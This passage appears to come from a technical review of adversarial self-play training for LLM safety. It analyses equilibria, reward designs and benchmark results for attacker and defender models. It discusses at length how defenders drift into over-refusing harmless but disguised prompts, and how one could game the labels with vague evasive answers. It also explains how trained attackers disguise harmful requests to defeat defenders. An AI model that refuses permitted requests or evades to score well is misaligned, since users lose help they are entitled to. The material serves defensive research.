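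$$V(\rho^*,\pi^*)\;\le\;V(\rho_0,\pi^*)=-1\;<\;0=V(\rho^*,\pi_0).$$

The defender would therefore gain by refusing everything, so the pair was not an equilibrium after all.

This proof treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, but a language model samples its answers. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the defender's average score on each prompt is at least zero. Suppose the defender answers a prompt well nine times in ten, scoring +0.5, and harmfully the other time, scoring −1. Its average on that prompt is $0.9\times0.5-0.1\times1=0.35$, which is possible in a Nash equilibrium as long as the attacker never sends the prompt. If the defender can average at most 0 on some other prompt, the attacker has no reason to send this one, so the harmful answers don't lower the defender's score.

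The assumption about refusals matters more in this averaged version. If the defender lost half a point for refusing a harmless request, the argument would guarantee only an average of at least −0.5 on each prompt. A defender whose safe answers score 0 could then give harmful answers half the time.

MAGIC's theorem closes this gap by using a stricter equilibrium, the subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. In the example, dropping the harmful answer would raise the average from 0.35 to 0.5, so a subgame-perfect defender can't keep it. More generally, every answer the defender might give to a prompt must have the highest score available for that prompt. Since a safe fallback always scores at least zero, none of those answers can be harmful.

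The stricter guarantee depends on a stricter assumption. The proof doesn't involve the attacker. It amounts to showing that a defender that always gives a top-scoring answer is safe whenever some safe answer scores at least zero. A language model gives almost every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so a trained defender can only come close to always giving a top-scoring answer. The convergence theorems also don't establish whether training a language model reaches either kind of equilibrium.

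### Blanket refusal and an ideal defender can both be equilibria

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) show in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that a useless defender and an ideal one can both be part of a Nash equilibrium in Self-RedTeam's idealised game. They call a prompt malicious if no safe answer to it scores above zero, so refusing is as good as anything else. On every other prompt, a helpful answer scores higher than a refusal. The ideal defender, which they call an oracle, gives the highest-scoring answer to every prompt. The comparison of the two defenders below uses an invented score of 0.8 for a helpful answer.

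| Defender | Malicious prompt | Ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Oracle | 0 | 0.8 |

If the attacker sends only malicious prompts, both defenders score 0, the highest score possible against this attacker. The attacker can't push either score below 0, so it gains nothing by changing strategy. Each defender is therefore in equilibrium with this attacker, and the training reward does not favor the useful one.

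The result for blanket refusal holds only if the attacker leaves the defender nothing to gain by answering. If one prompt in ten were ordinary, the oracle would average 0.08 and blanket refusal would still score 0, so a defender that refused everything would do better by changing. La Malfa and colleagues restrict their argument to attackers that stay close to a reference attacker that meets this condition, because they argue that attacks should keep their meaning as they adapt. The condition is realistic for an attacker that can choose any prompt, because ordinary prompts only give a helpful defender the chance to earn points.

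Subgame perfection would exclude blanket refusal as well as occasional harmful answers, because refusing an ordinary prompt earns 0 when the defender could earn 0.8. But training improves the defender only on prompts like those it receives. If the attacker never sends ordinary prompts, training won't correct the defender for refusing them. The developers therefore have to add ordinary prompts to the training data themselves.

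### How benign seeds change the incentive

All five co-training systems include benign seeds and reward the defender for answering them. In Self-RedTeam, one part of the reward depends on whether the answer is harmful and another on whether the defender was right to refuse or comply. Liu and colleagues treat the sizes of the two parts as settings. With both set to 1, the defender's totals are:

| Defender's answer | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
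|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 0 |
| Full compliance | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless answer that isn't a refusal | 0 | 2 |

On an equal mix of harmful and benign prompts, a defender that refuses everything earns an average reward of 1, while one that refuses only the harmful prompts earns 2. If the defender can tell the two kinds apart, it gains by switching to selective refusal, so refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium.

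With these settings, a refusal still never scores below zero, as the safety theorem assumes. That would no longer hold if the refusal part were larger than the harm part. Liu and colleagues argue that the theorem also applies "verbatim" if one treats the extra requirements as constraints, including that the defender must not refuse benign requests. The proof then needs changing, because it falls back on a defender that refuses everything, which this constraint forbids. A defender that refuses only harmful prompts could replace it, but it would have to know which prompts are harmful.

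A good disguise takes that knowledge away. Suppose the attacker rewrites harmful and benign seeds so that they look the same, and a share $h$ of these prompts is harmful. Refusing them all earns $2h$ on average. Complying with them all earns

$$-2h+2(1-h)=2-4h.$$

Refusing is better when $2h>2-4h$, that is, when more than a third of the prompts are harmful. With $a$ points for harm and $b$ points for refusing or complying correctly, the threshold is

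$$h>\frac{b}{a+2b}.$$

MAGIC uses 1 point for harm and 0.5 for refusal, which lowers the threshold to a quarter. Without the refusal reward, $b$ is zero and refusing scores higher however few prompts are harmful. Raising $b$ moves the threshold toward a half but never reaches it, because the same term also rewards the defender for refusing harmful prompts. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC draw equal numbers of harmful and benign seeds, so refusing scores higher when the disguise is perfect, whatever the sizes of the two rewards.

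The update rule can change this threshold. GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their spread, which removes the difference between a 4-point gap on harmful prompts and a 2-point gap on benign ones. A group with five refusals and three compliant answers produces equally strong updates in either case, toward refusing if the seed was harmful and toward complying if it was benign. The effective threshold under GRPO is therefore a half, even with MAGIC's settings. Self-RedTeam normalises over the whole batch, which preserves the relative sizes of the gaps and keeps the threshold at a third.

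The defender can also give a vague, harmless answer (the third row of the table), which earns as much as full compliance on a benign prompt and avoids the −2 on a harmful one. On average, it earns more than refusing when fewer than half of the prompts the defender can't tell apart are harmful. Self-RedTeam's labels don't measure whether an answer is useful, so a defender could learn to be evasive instead of refusing, and its benign compliance rate would still be high.

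Prompts in a real run are rarely all transparent or all indistinguishable. With equal numbers of harmful and benign seeds and a threshold of a third, the defender does best to refuse a prompt unless a benign seed is at least twice as likely as a harmful one to produce it. This is a cautious rule for a public chatbot. If one user request in a hundred is harmful, and harmful and harmless requests are equally likely to use a certain wording, 99 percent of the requests with that wording are harmless. The defender would still refuse them, because half of such requests in training were harmful. Developers may want that much caution for the most dangerous subjects, but probably not for all subjects.

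The attacker benefits from making the two classes look alike. If the classes are equally common and the disguise is perfect, the defender's best possible average score falls from 2 to 1. Refusing everything then becomes an equilibrium again, even with benign seeds. The defender can't do better by answering, and an attacker that has to keep each seed's class can't change its score against a defender that always refuses. The equilibrium is fragile because nothing stops the attacker from drifting back toward prompts whose class is easy to tell, which would make answering worthwhile for the defender.

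AdvGame's rubric for harmful requests gives a refusal 3 to 5 points out of 10 and a good deflection 8 to 10, so the corresponding failure is to deflect everything rather than refuse everything. As a made-up example, suppose a deflection earns 9 points on a harmful prompt and 1 on a benign one, while compliance earns 0 on a harmful prompt and 9 on a benign one. A defender that can't tell the prompts apart would then score higher by always deflecting if more than about 47 percent of them are harmful.

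### How far defenders have moved toward refusal

The largest drop measured in a co-training run occurred in the GRPO version of AdvGame, with Llama-3.1-8B as the defender. Paulus and colleagues tested three versions of AdvGame on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts. One version uses IPO (identity preference optimization), which replaces the logistic loss in online DPO with a squared loss. All figures are percentages.

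| Training | Llama, attack success | Llama, benign compliance | Qwen, attack success | Qwen, benign compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.6 | 98.8 | 69.6 | 100.0 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 1.5 | 45.6 | 22.3 | 93.6 |
| AdvGame with online DPO | 6.4 | 69.9 | 8.5 | 94.4 |
| AdvGame with IPO | 6.3 | 78.8 | 7.8 | 91.6 |

Attacks almost never worked on the Llama defender trained with GRPO, but it also refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Its score, benign compliance minus attack success, was 44, barely above the original model's 40. Most of its apparent safety therefore came from refusing more often, with little improvement in telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The version trained with IPO scored 73, so the same base model could learn to tell them apart much better.

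In a similar case from Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues trained Llama by self-play without private reasoning. Its compliance on the same benchmark fell from 98.4 to 52.8 percent, while attack success fell from 67.5 to 2.4 percent. A Llama model that started without refusals ended at 47.0 percent compliance after the same kind of training.

These defenders mainly refused harmless prompts built like jailbreaks, and none refused everything. On XSTest, where the prompts are plainly worded but contain alarming words, the GRPO defender's compliance fell only from 84.4 to 80.8 percent, and that of the Self-RedTeam defender without private reasoning rose from 92.4 to 98.5 percent. Testing only on XSTest would therefore have missed both collapses. Paulus and colleagues call over-refusal on WildJailbreak structural and over-refusal on XSTest lexical.

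Some methods other than co-training have produced models that come closer to refusing everything. LifelongSA also uses an attacker and a defender, but trains them in two rounds and retrains the defender from scratch each time. When Paulus and colleagues tested its published Llama 3 model, it answered only 11.2 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, and attacks succeeded 0.1 percent of the time. Its Arena-Hard score was 4.4, compared with 41.0 for AdvGame's main Llama defender.

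Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training instead of rewriting its prompts, produced the most extreme result. Liu and colleagues found that a Llama model trained this way complied with only 0.4 percent of XSTest's harmless requests. But the same model still answered 82.4 percent of the disguised harmless prompts in WildJailbreak.

Compliance rates vary a lot between papers. Paulus and colleagues tested another Llama model trained with latent adversarial training, and it complied with 62.0 percent of XSTest prompts. They also tested circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers, and report 48.4 percent compliance on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, while Liu and colleagues report 89.2 percent. The two papers used different versions of Llama and different judges, so comparisons within a paper are more reliable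 than comparisons between papers.

Many co-training runs preserved most of the defender's compliance with harmless prompts. Self-RedTeam's three Qwen defenders, which also had supervised training on ordinary conversations, answered 96.6 to 97.9 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 99.2 percent. AdvGRPO's Qwen defenders still answered about nine in ten harmless prompts or more, and DACE's complied with XSTest's harmless requests as often as the original model did.

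La Malfa and colleagues retested Self-RedTeam's Qwen defenders and found compliance of at least 99.2 percent on WildJailbreak. On XSTest, compliance was 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points lower than for the original models, a difference of four to seven prompts out of 250. They treat this as a sign that Self-RedTeam sacrifices helpfulness for safety. Compliance was lower at all three model sizes, but the differences are so small that the evidence for a real loss is weak.

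### Why some defenders refused so much more

The worst co-training results all come from Llama defenders. Liu and colleagues describe Llama-3.1-8B as known for refusing too much, but before training, the model answered almost as many harmless prompts as Qwen on both benchmarks. If Llama is more prone to over-refusal, the tendency appeared only once training began.

Paulus and colleagues instead blame the Llama attacker, which they think wrote too few kinds of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. But they changed the attacker and the defender together, so the comparison with Qwen can't separate their effects. They also cite a gap between compliance in training and compliance on a validation set, but their published curves are for Qwen and so provide little evidence about the Llama attacker.

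Their explanation concerns the online DPO version, whose compliance fell to 69.9 percent. It can't fully account for the 45.6 percent compliance under GRPO, because all the Llama runs started from the same attacker and used the same seeds. The difference may come from the update rule or from the judging, since the main GRPO version scored answers one at a time and the other versions compared them in pairs. An attacker trained under a different rule may also have learned to write different prompts.

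The GRPO run also damaged the Llama defender's general ability. Its Arena-Hard score fell from 33.6 to 20.7 and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 29.9 to 18.3 percent, while the online DPO version improved on both tests. The refusals may therefore be part of a broader failure in the GRPO run. Self-RedTeam's Llama defender without private reasoning is a clearer example of over-refusal, because its compliance nearly halved while its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell only from 24.7 to 23.3 percent.

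More cautious models usually refuse some harmless prompts. Among the Llama defenders, those with the lowest attack success generally answered the fewest harmless prompts, as expected from the reward threshold. The size of this loss differs between models. At attack success rates of 6 to 9 percent, AdvGame's Qwen defenders answered more than 90 percent of the harmless prompts, while its Llama defenders answered 70 to 79 percent. The Qwen defenders were better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the reward's bias toward refusal matters less when few prompts are ambiguous.

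### Benign rewrites and helpfulness rewards

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Paulus and colleagues trained a defender without benign seeds, so their papers don't measure how far such a defender would collapse. Self-RedTeam's reward suggests that the collapse could be severe, because refusal would earn the top score on every prompt. A KL penalty would offer little protection, because it penalises changes in the defender's behaviour only on the prompts in the training batch, and none of those would be benign.

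The evidence is better on whether the benign prompts need to be disguised. In the MAGIC ablation described earlier, a Qwen defender trained only on plain prompts refused about half of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts. Adding a frozen attacker to rewrite the seeds raised compliance with these harmless prompts to 91.6 percent without making attacks more successful. A defender that has never seen a harmless request in disguise may learn to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm.

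Training on plain prompts doesn't always have this effect. When Liu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on fixed prompts, it kept 98.5 percent compliance, but attacks succeeded 59.4 percent of the time. Their defender had become permissive while MAGIC's had become cautious, yet the two were about equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Subtracting attack success from compliance gives 39 for their defender and 37 for MAGIC's, although the papers used different judges. Training against the frozen attacker raised MAGIC's score to 79, so practice on disguised prompts seems to improve the defender's judgment as well as its willingness to answer.

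AdvGRPO is a partial exception. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' objective, the attacker works only on harmful requests, and the defender receives benign ones unchanged. Its Qwen defender still answered most disguised harmless prompts, possibly because GPT-4.1 scores its answers to benign requests on how well they address the request and how much detail they give. Refusals score badly, but so do vague replies, which Self-RedTeam's labels would accept. The systems differ in too many other ways to credit the helpfulness score alone.

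Benign seeds help prevent this collapse only if they stay benign when the attacker rewrites them. Suppose the attacker rewrites equal numbers of harmful and benign seeds, keeps all the harmful ones harmful, and turns 80 percent of the benign ones into harmful requests. Then 90 percent of the rewritten prompts are harmful, and the defender can earn nearly the full reward by refusing anything that looks rewritten. This is one reason Self-RedTeam rewards the attacker for keeping each seed's class and AdvGame rejects unfaithful rewrites.

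The attacker also needs a reason to keep improving its harmless prompts. In Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC and DACE, it is rewarded when the defender refuses or deflects one. In DACE, Yu and colleagues also count a needless refusal as a successful attack when they calculate the diversity bonus, so the attacker can earn the full bonus by finding a rarely used kind of harmless prompt that the defender refuses. This bonus rule addresses the weakness that Paulus and colleagues suspect in their Llama attacker, although DACE's ablations don't isolate the rule's effect on compliance. Paulus and colleagues suggest adding extra harmless prompts when the attacker is weak, but they didn't do so in their own runs, to keep the interaction between the two models easier to study.

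A developer training an AI agent can include a benign task in every attack, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, so that the agent gets less reward for abandoning the task than for finishing it while resisting the attack.

### Supervised fine-tuning and private reasoning

Self-RedTeam has two more remedies. The first is supervised fine-tuning alongside the reinforcement learning. The original model answers 30,000 prompts, with a line of reasoning for each answer. Half the prompts are harmless WildJailbreak requests and half are general prompts from HelpSteer3. Liu and colleagues remove harmful answers and mistaken refusals, which make up less than 3 percent of the data, and train the defender to reproduce the rest so that it keeps answering ordinary requests as it did before. The second remedy is to have both the attacker and the defender reason privately before they write.

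The table shows the effect of adding each remedy to self-play. The first number in each cell is benign compliance on WildJailbreak and the second is attack success, both in percent.

| Model | No private reasoning | Private reasoning | Private reasoning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.2 / 31.6 | 94.8 / 51.0 | 96.6 / 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.2 / 37.3 | 94.0 / 31.8 | 97.9 / 48.9 |
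| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.8 / 30.8 | 95.5 / 27.2 | 96.9 / 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.8 / 2.4 | 85.2 / 14.0 | 93.6 / 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 47.0 / 6.2 | 91.8 / 53.6 | 80.6 / 24.0 |

Liu and colleagues compare the 52.8 percent in the first column with the 93.6 percent in the last to show how much private reasoning matters for Llama, but that comparison reflects both remedies together. Reasoning alone raised compliance to 85.2 percent, which is still most of the gain. The difference between compliance and attack success rose from 50 to 71 points, so the standard Llama defender became better at telling the prompts apart.

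The result for the Llama model without refusals is less encouraging. Reasoning simply made it more permissive, raising compliance by 45 points and attack success by 47, so the difference between the two fell from 41 to 38. Reasoning also made the smallest Qwen model more permissive, and its difference fell from 58 to 44.

Fine-tuning raised both compliance and attack success for four of the five models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compliance rose by 4 points and attack success by 17, which is a bad tradeoff if the goal is safety on disguised prompts. The fine-tuning data contain no examples of correct refusals to harmful prompts, which may partly explain the rise in attack success. The benefit to general conversation, described earlier, is a better reason to use fine-tuning.

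Fine-tuning moved the Llama model without refusals the other way, making it both safer and less compliant. The cause isn't clear. Compliance had a standard deviation of 7 points across eight saved versions of the fine-tuned defender, so chance could explain part of the 11-point drop, though the fall in attack success is much larger.

It is also unclear which role benefits from the reasoning. Removing it affects both the attacker and the defender, and self-play without reasoning produced the least varied attacks in Self-RedTeam. The Llama defender may have refused too much because it could not reason before answering, or because its attacker wrote too narrow a range of harmless prompts. MAGIC requires reasoning only from the attacker, because Wen and colleagues found that requiring it from the defender reduced the defender's general capability. Its Qwen defender kept 96.8 percent compliance,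 but Qwen also did well in Self-RedTeam when neither role reasoned. Running Self-RedTeam on Llama with reasoning only for the attacker would be a more informative test.

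## One set of weights for both roles, or two

Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both attacker and defender, so the updates that taught its Llama defender to refuse more often also changed its attacker. SSP shares weights too, while most other systems train separate models. People who favour sharing expect practice at attacking to help the defender, while critics expect the opposing rewards to interfere with each other.

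### The case for sharing

The clearest advantage of sharing one set of weights is that it saves memory. Liu and colleagues report that self-play needs no more GPU memory than training the defender alone on fixed prompts, and each of their runs fitted on four GPUs. As a rule of thumb, standard training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so training a second 14-billion-parameter model would add roughly 224 gigabytes.

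An attacker that shares the defender's weights also can't fall behind, because every update changes both. This advantage comes mostly from the update schedule, though, since two separate models that update in the same step, as AdvGame's do, don't lag either.

The more interesting argument for sharing weights is that a network that has learned to disguise a request may already represent the features that give the disguise away, and the defender can then use those features. Wang and colleagues make a related claim about SSP, that opposing pressures on one policy force it to balance inventive attacks with robust defence. Whether that happens depends on how the two pressures combine.

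### What the shared update does

La Malfa and colleagues write both objectives as functions of the same weights $\theta$. Leaving out the seed and the role instructions, as they do, the defender maximises

$$J_D(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

and the attacker maximises $J_A(\theta)=-J_D(\theta)$. The full gradients of these objectives are exact opposites, so they add up to zero, and a model that followed both would never move. Training works only because each role's gradient passes through the tokens that the role itself wrote:

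$$g_D=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad g_A=-\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

The defender's gradient, $g_D$, treats the prompt as fixed, and the attacker's, $g_A$, treats the defender's behaviour as fixed. Self-RedTeam follows the sum $g_D+g_A$, apart from normalisation, clipping and the KL penalty. La Malfa and colleagues arrive at the same sum but wrongly equate it with the sum of the full gradients, which is zero because those gradients cancel.

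La Malfa and colleagues then argue from the sign of the reward. When the defender resists an attack, the update makes its answer more likely and the attack less likely. When the attack succeeds, both effects reverse. They conclude that the model learns to avoid prompts it already handles instead of finding stronger ones. They call this self-consistency and expect it to make both roles stall at a mediocre level.

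The signs don't support that conclusion, because two separate models would receive the same pushes. Any attacker should write fewer of the attacks that fail. La Malfa and colleagues also calculate that a defender step of size $\eta$ changes the attacker's objective by $\eta\langle\nabla J_A,\nabla J_D\rangle$, and they worry about the case where the two gradients align. In a strictly zero-sum game they can't align, because the change is always $-\eta\lVert\nabla J_D\rVert^2$, which means only that the attacker loses what the defender gains.

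The gradients through each role's own tokens give a better test. To first order, one shared step raises the defender's score against the old attacker by

$$\eta\big(\lVert g_D\rVert^2+\langle g_D,g_A\rangle\big)$$

and raises the attacker's score against the old defender by

$$\eta\big(\lVert g_A\rVert^2+\langle g_D,g_A\rangle\big).$$

With separate weights, the inner product $\langle g_D,g_A\rangle$ disappears from both roles' rates of improvement. When the weights are shared and the two gradients are equally long, a cosine of −0.5 between them makes each role improve half as fast as it would alone. A cosine of +0.5 makes each improve one and a half times as fast, which is what supporters of sharing hope for.

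The defender's logged score changes by the difference between these two quantities, $\eta(\lVert g_D\rVert^2-\lVert g_A\rVert^2)$, because the inner product cancels. A conflict between the two gradients could therefore slow both roles without affecting the reward curve at that step.

The algebra doesn't determine the sign of the inner product. Opposite rewards don't determine it either, because the two roles produce different text under different instructions, and a large network may handle them with largely separate features. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a numerical analysis in which the gradients do conflict when one model learns both roles. This supports the criticism more directly than the original derivation does.

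### Normalising each role separately

To handle the opposing rewards, Liu and colleagues normalise advantages separately for each role, the step they found critical. They use GRPO's calculation, but take the mean and standard deviation over all of a role's turns in the batch rather than within a group.

In a hypothetical batch with equal numbers of defender and attacker turns, the defender's rewards average +1.5 and the attacker's −1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Over all turns together, the rewards average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.80.

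| Turn | Reward | Normalised jointly | Normalised by role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer by the defender | 0.5 | +0.28 | −1 |
| Good attack by the attacker | −0.5 | −0.28 | +1 |

Joint normalisation would reward the defender for a below-average answer and punish the attacker for an above-average attack. These errors average out over many samples, as any constant error in the baseline does. But the useful part of each update would be 55 percent as large, while the noise would stay about the same.

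Separate normalisation for each role also keeps the role with more variable rewards from dominating updates to the shared weights. But it can't remove a conflict between the two roles' gradients, because rescaling gradients doesn't change the angle between them.

### The objections from AdvGame and MAGIC

Another objection to sharing weights from Paulus and colleagues is that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to will "necessarily be unsafe" as a defender. "Necessarily" is too strong, since writing a disguised request is different from answering one, and Self-RedTeam's defenders give fewer harmful answers than the original models. A separately trained defender can also write attacks, since even an ordinary Qwen model writes some that work.

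The objection to sharing weights is stronger when the model will be released. Self-play rewards the shared model for writing good attacks, and a user who can imitate the attacker's instructions may be able to get the model to write them. A developer who trains two models can release the defender and keep the attacker private.

Paulus and colleagues also warn of degenerate outcomes, such as an attacker that refuses to write attacks. Sharing weights makes this harder to prevent, because both roles have to start from the same model. AdvGame could remove the refusals from its Llama attacker and leave the defender's in place. Liu and colleagues, who used one set of weights, could only remove them from both roles. On HarmBench's adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded against the resulting defender 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 14.4 percent for a defender that started training with its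 refusals intact.

In small-scale experiments for GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues used this freedom more fully. Their attacker started from an internal model trained only to be helpful, and their defender from a smaller GPT-5-series model. Later attackers were nearly always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved defender. But the experiments didn't test shared weights, so they don't show that separate weights caused the improvement.

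Wen and colleagues say that sharing weights between the attacker and defender "inevitably leads to gradient conflicts", so they trained MAGIC's two models separately. They don't measure the gradients, and their ablations don't include a version of MAGIC with shared weights. Their main evidence is a comparison with Self-RedTeam. On WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded 25.5 percent of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam defender and 2.3 percent of the time against MAGIC's. But Qwen3Guard, which judged whether the attacks succeeded, was also used to train MAGIC, and the two systems also differ in attacker warm-up, update rule and schedule.

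These other differences can also favour Self-RedTeam. Self-RedTeam's 14-billion-parameter defender won 42.5 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 31.0 percent for MAGIC's, but only Self-RedTeam mixes in supervised training on ordinary conversations.

### Two adapters on a frozen base

La Malfa and colleagues propose a compromise called anchored bipolicy self-play. They freeze the base model and give each role its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

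$$W+BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. A matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million entries, but at a rank of 16 the two small matrices together have only 128,000. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, an adapter of this rank adds about 80 million weights, or 1.1 percent.

The system loads the attacker's adapter to write a prompt and the defender's to answer it. Each role's update changes only its own adapter, so the inner product in the shared update is zero. In the later paper, La Malfa and colleagues prove that if the objective is smooth, a small enough update to the defender always improves the defender's score against the current attacker. They note that this doesn't imply convergence, safety or robustness. The same proof would apply to any two models with separate weights. The attacker still affects the defender's training through the prompts it sends.

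La Malfa and colleagues compared the attackers on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Each attacker faced the original Qwen model in the transfer test and the other method's defender in cross-play. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Test | Model size | Self-RedTeam's attacker | Adapter attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 3B | 18 | 35 |
| Transfer | 7B | 9 | 24 |
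| Cross-play | 3B | 6 | 17 |
| Cross-play | 7B | 6 | 18 |

The paper describes the adapter attackers as around 10 percent better in cross-play and 15 percent better in transfer, but these figures are percentage points. The adapter attackers succeeded about two to three times as often. The gaps are all at least 2.5 standard errors wide, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain them, although a second training run might give different attackers.

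The transfer test is the better evidence, because both attackers face the same target. In cross-play the defenders differ too, so a gap could come from a stronger adapter attacker or a weaker Self-RedTeam defender. Neither test includes an untrained attacker, so it isn't clear whether self-play weakened Self-RedTeam's attacker, as the self-consistency argument predicts, or only failed to strengthen it.

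At 3 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam's attacker often wrote advice about improving a prompt instead of a usable prompt, according to an analysis by GPT-5.4 that La Malfa and colleagues reproduce. This is a simpler explanation for some of the gap at that size. Self-RedTeam's attacks averaged 59 tokens, against 233 for the adapter attacker. At 14 billion parameters, the averages were much closer, at 122 and 136.

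The defenders show the same narrowing with size. These are attack success rates in percent, with WildGuardTest and HarmBench limited to adversarial prompts.

| Size | Defender | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Self-RedTeam | 23.4 | 88.5 | 60.3 | 15.6 |
| 3B | Adapter | 12.2 | 72.1 | 32.0 | 8.8 |
| 7B | Self-RedTeam | 17.8 | 72.6 | 42.3 | 15.6 |
| 7B | Adapter | 16.9 | 75.6 | 38.3 | 15.6 |
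| 14B | Self-RedTeam | 11.6 | 66.1 | 46.7 | 5.6 |
| 14B | Adapter | 13.1 | 70.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 |

The adapter defender is clearly safer at 3 billion parameters and about equal at 7 billion. At 14 billion it does worse on three of the four tests. A larger network may have more capacity to keep the roles separate, so sharing weights would do less harm. Or the adapter may be too small to change a larger model enough.

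The comparison may also understate Self-RedTeam's performance. Liu and colleagues report 48.9 percent on WildJailbreak for their 7-billion-parameter defender, well below the 72.6 percent in this comparison. The two papers' figures for the original model differ by only about three points. Differences in the saved model or the prompt format could explain the defender gap. La Malfa and colleagues also chose each adapter defender from three or four saved versions.

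Separating the roles doesn't guarantee stable training. One rejected version, a 7-billion-parameter run with larger adapters, collapsed. It looked normal at step 50, but by step 100 the defender complied with only 3.2 percent of XSTest's harmless requests, and attacks succeeded 98.4 percent of the time on HarmBench. Runs that collapsed typically produced strings of exclamation marks. If this one did too, its attack success rate reflects how the test labels nonsense more than any real harm.

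### What the comparisons can show

Anchored bipolicy self-play keeps Self-RedTeam's reward, training judge and basic update rule, which makes it the closest available comparison. But it both separates the roles and replaces full training with adapters. Full training may explain why the 3-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model's average on five reasoning tests fell from 74.5 to 67.1 percent, while the adapter version scored 73.8. A single adapter shared by both roles would distinguish the two effects, but La Malfa and colleagues didn't train one.

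AdvGame gives a rough upper limit on how much separate weights matter. Its GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam, and Paulus and colleagues tested all three defenders below with the same judge. The figures are attack success rates for Qwen, in percent.

| Defender | Weights | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | Separate | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
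| AdvGame with online DPO | Separate | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |

The step from Self-RedTeam to the GRPO version of AdvGame accounts for 58 percent of AdvGame's total lead on WildJailbreak, but only 16 percent on HarmBench and 18 percent on DAN. That step also changes the payoffs and the training judge, so separate weights may account for even less of the lead. The rest comes from differences between the GRPO and online DPO versions, which both use separate weights. Separate weights could still contribute more if they help online DPO more than GRPO.

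*Reflections and Fragments*, which shares two authors with Self-RedTeam (Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques), uses separate adapters for the attacker and defender throughout. It trains them on models with up to 35 billion parameters, for attacks that spread a harmful goal over several harmless-looking turns. To distinguish a stronger defender from a weaker attacker, La Malfa and colleagues pair trained and untrained versions of each role in all four combinations. They report that both roles improved, but they did not train a shared-weight version for comparison.

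A cleaner experiment would apply that test to shared and separate weights, each with full training and with adapters. All four systems would need the same starting model, reward, judge and update rule, and several runs each. Logging the cosine similarity between the two roles' gradients in the shared-weight runs would show whether they conflict and whether the conflict shrinks as models grow.

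## Update rules and schedules that affect stability

The online DPO version of AdvGame made the Qwen defender much safer than the GRPO version did. The two versions differ in the update rule, how the judge scores answers, and which model writes the text both sides learn from.

### Sampling from a slow average

In most reinforcement learning, the model in training writes its own training examples. AdvGame's online DPO version instead keeps a second copy of the attacker and of the defender. Each copy is an EMA model, an exponential moving average of the weights that the trained model has had so far. The copies write the prompts and answers, the judge compares them, and the trained models learn from the comparisons. Each copy $\bar\theta$ then moves part of the way toward the newly trained weights $\theta$:

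$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\bar\theta_t+\gamma\,\theta_{t+1}$$

The idea comes from Nash-MD, where the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model. Sampling exactly from that blend would require adding up a score for every possible answer, so Paulus and colleagues average the two models' weights instead.

They set $\gamma$ to 0.95 and call it a decay rate, which usually means the share of the old average that is kept at each step. On that reading, the copy lags the trained model by 19 steps on average. Their formula instead implies that 95 percent of the copy is the newest weights, which gives a lag of about a twentieth of a step. The decay-rate reading is more plausible, because a copy almost identical to the trained model could hardly have had the effects in the table below. Even with the longer lag, the copy soon stops resembling a blend with the reference model,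 whose share falls to 0.6 percent after 100 steps.

The table shows attack success rates in percent for the Qwen defender, along with its Arena-Hard score.

| Update rule | Model that writes the text | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 |
| Online DPO | Slow average | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Online DPO | Current model | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
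| GRPO | Current model | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 51.5 |
| GRPO | Slow average | 33.6 | 55.6 | 63.7 | 56.4 |

Without the slow average, online DPO achieved only 33 to 43 percent of its usual reduction in attack success. Removing the average weakened the defense more than freezing the attacker's skill or scoring answers one at a time. The effect reversed with GRPO, where the slow average left the defender no safer than the original model on HarmBench and much less safe on DAN, although the defender's general ability improved.

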